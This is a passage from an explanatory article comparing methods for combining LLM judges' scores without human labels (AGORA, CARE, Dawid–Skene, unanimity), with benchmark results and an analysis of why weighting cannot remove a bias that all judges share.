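AGORA uses EM to estimate the items' qualities and the judges' parameters. When items have scores for several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, it also estimates how closely the criteria are related and uses each as evidence about the others. The estimated quality is roughly a weighted average in which a judge's weight is proportional to αᵢ² times a factor that measures how well the judge's thresholds separate items of that quality.

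#### When weighting starts to beat the mean

Ahn defines accuracy as the squared correlation between the combined score and the true quality. The mean falls short of the best possible accuracy by some gap Δ, however many items there are, because it ignores differences between judges. AGORA falls short because it has to estimate its parameters, but this loss shrinks to about κ/N with N items, where κ depends on the judges. AGORA should therefore be more accurate when

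N > κ/Δ

For a simplified version of the model, Ahn shows that Δ is zero when the judges are equally reliable and grows with the square of the relative spread in their reliability.

In Ahn's example, the scores of five judges have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with true quality. The best possible accuracy is 0.793 and the mean reaches 0.744. According to the theory, AGORA has an even chance of beating the mean with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. Simulations suggest this is slightly optimistic, since AGORA won 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% with 100. If the correlations ranged only from 0.5 to 0.7, AGORA would need about 91 items for an even chance and 212 for a 90% chance, by the same formula.

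Ahn also compares how many items AGORA and Dawid–Skene need when the true quality falls into a few classes and both models are correct. In the calculated examples, Dawid–Skene needs about 3.6 times as many items as AGORA on a three-point scale and 12 times as many on a five-point scale. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two methods do equally well because both estimate two numbers per judge.

#### Results with current judges

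Ahn drew 100 random pools of five judges from ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings, first for samples of 50 items and then for the full datasets.

| | Summaries (50 / 1,600) | Dialogue replies (50 / 360) | Translations (50 / 19,725) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Mean without highest and lowest score | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.718 / 0.705 | 0.439 / 0.438 |
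| Mean without the judge that agrees least | 0.538 / 0.562 | 0.719 / 0.710 | 0.452 / 0.437 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

AGORA beat the mean in at least 95% of the pools on each benchmark, even with 50 items, while Dawid–Skene did worse than the mean at that size. But the gains are small, and on the summaries and translations, dropping the judge that agrees least with the others achieves most or all of them. Most of the ratings concern qualities such as coherence and fluency, so they are only indirect evidence about judging truth.

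### CARE: separating quality from shared influences

AGORA assumes that the judges' scores are independent once an item's quality is fixed. This assumption fails if, for example, several judges give higher scores to longer answers. *CARE* models such influences as additional hidden variables.

The method starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of judges is related after accounting for all the others. It splits this matrix into direct links between a few judges and hidden factors that affect many judges. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, assumes the strongest factor is quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. On a set of peer reviews, one of the remaining factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

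CARE-Tensor, a version for yes-or-no judgments and preferences, divides the judges into three groups with few links between them. It uses the way scores vary together across the groups to estimate the typical scores for each combination of answer quality (high or low) and the influence (present or absent). It then calculates the probability that an answer is good by adding the probability that it is good and the influence is present to the probability that it is good and the influence is absent.

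The paper tested both versions with 11 to 20 small models as judges. These are the accuracies for classification and preferences:

| | Unweighted vote | Average score | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Better reply (PKU) | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
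| Safer reply (PKU) | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred reply (SHP) | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Better summary | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the unweighted vote and the average on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD was worse than the average on three. For numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error on all six datasets tested. The paper's headline figure is a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback relative to majority voting. Relative to a plain average of the scores, the reduction is 9%.

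Ahn's tests were less favourable to CARE. It beat the mean on the full datasets, but on samples of 50 it only matched the mean on summaries and did worse on dialogue replies and translations.

Another test in the paper comes closer to judging truth. The judges saw six types of worthless reply, such as the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, next to the correct answer. The unweighted vote accepted 44% to 67% of each type. CARE-Tensor accepted none of two types but still accepted 37% to 50% of each of the other four.

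### Requiring unanimity

A stricter approach is to accept an answer only if all models judge it true. This needs no weights, but one bad judge can block every answer. A judge that rejects half of all answers at random would halve the number accepted without making the accepted ones more reliable. Correct log-odds weighting would give that judge a weight of zero.

*Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) tested unanimity on 78 multiple-choice questions in the style of India's civil service examination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the questions and their answers, and human experts found 57 of the answers (73.1%) correct. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then answered the questions, and the method accepted an answer only if the models agreed. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

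| | Accepted | Correct among accepted | Precision | Correct but rejected | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 78 | 57 | 73.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Two models agree | 49 | 46 | 93.9% | 11 | 18 |
| Three models agree | 45 | 43 | 95.6% | 14 | 19 |

The counts for two models follow from the reported precision and F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct answers accepted. For three models, Naik lists the last two numbers in the opposite order, but only the order given here fits the 57 correct answers.

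Precision rose even though fewer correct answers were available. With two models, correct answers fell from 57 to 46 and wrong ones from 21 to 3. Adding the third model removed one more wrong answer but also three correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as a missing one. Accepting an answer when two of the three models agreed gave a precision of 86.9%.

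The test is large enough to show that agreement filters out many mistakes, but not to measure the remaining error rate. The 95% intervals for precision are 83.5% to 97.9% for two models and 85.2% to 98.8% for three, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Showing with 95% confidence that precision exceeds 99% would take about 300 accepted answers with no mistakes. Claude also checked questions it had written itself, and all the questions were for one examination.

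How many answers a unanimity rule rejects depends on the questions. In *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2025), four models took turns writing advanced probability questions for the other three. All three gave the same answer to 74% of Gemini's questions but only 49.5% of Llama's. Nobody independently checked the answers, so the experiment can't show how often the unanimous ones were right.

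#### Nine judges who agree

Kohli's panel of nine judges, whose combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones, provides a larger test. All nine gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, unanimous labels would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Requiring unanimity would also have left 681 pairs unlabeled, although the unweighted vote was right on about 430 of them.

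Kohli then tried to make the judges less alike. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the responses all left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason first reduced the number to 1.94, because their errors became more similar. For comparison, panels of ten simulated from the human labels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

The result was similar on RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two replies and the panel was worth 1.99 votes. The unweighted vote, Dawid–Skene and weights based on measured accuracy all scored 92.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 95.5%.

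### Why weights can't remove a bias that all judges share

Suppose every judge gives higher scores to longer answers, to the same degree. Judge i's score for answer j is then

xᵢⱼ = θⱼ + bLⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where θⱼ is the true quality, Lⱼ the length, b the strength of the bias and eᵢⱼ the judge's own error. With any weights that add up to 1, the combined score is

θⱼ + bLⱼ + the weighted sum of the errors

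Weighting can reduce the last term but doesn't change bLⱼ, so a long false answer can still outrank a short true one, however many judges there are. Yes-or-no verdicts don't avoid this problem, because a false answer that every judge accepts wins under any positive weights.

Label-free estimation can't detect the bias either, because θⱼ + bLⱼ explains the judges' agreement just as well as true quality would. A judge without the bias would disagree with the others more often and could get a lower weight. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits biases that all judges share and advises against using it in place of human evaluation when the stakes are high.

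If the strength of the bias varies between judges, weights can in principle remove it. Suppose one judge has a bias of b and another has 2b. Weights of 2 and −1 cancel the bias and keep the quality signal. But if the judges' own errors are independent and equally large, the weighted score has five times the error variance of a single judge, while a plain average has half the variance of a single judge.

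Finding such weights requires knowing which part of the scores is bias. CARE usually assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality, which would be wrong if length influenced the scores more than quality did. The paper therefore suggests using a small set of human-rated answers when this assumption is in doubt. To expose a preference for length, the set should include long wrong answers and short correct ones.
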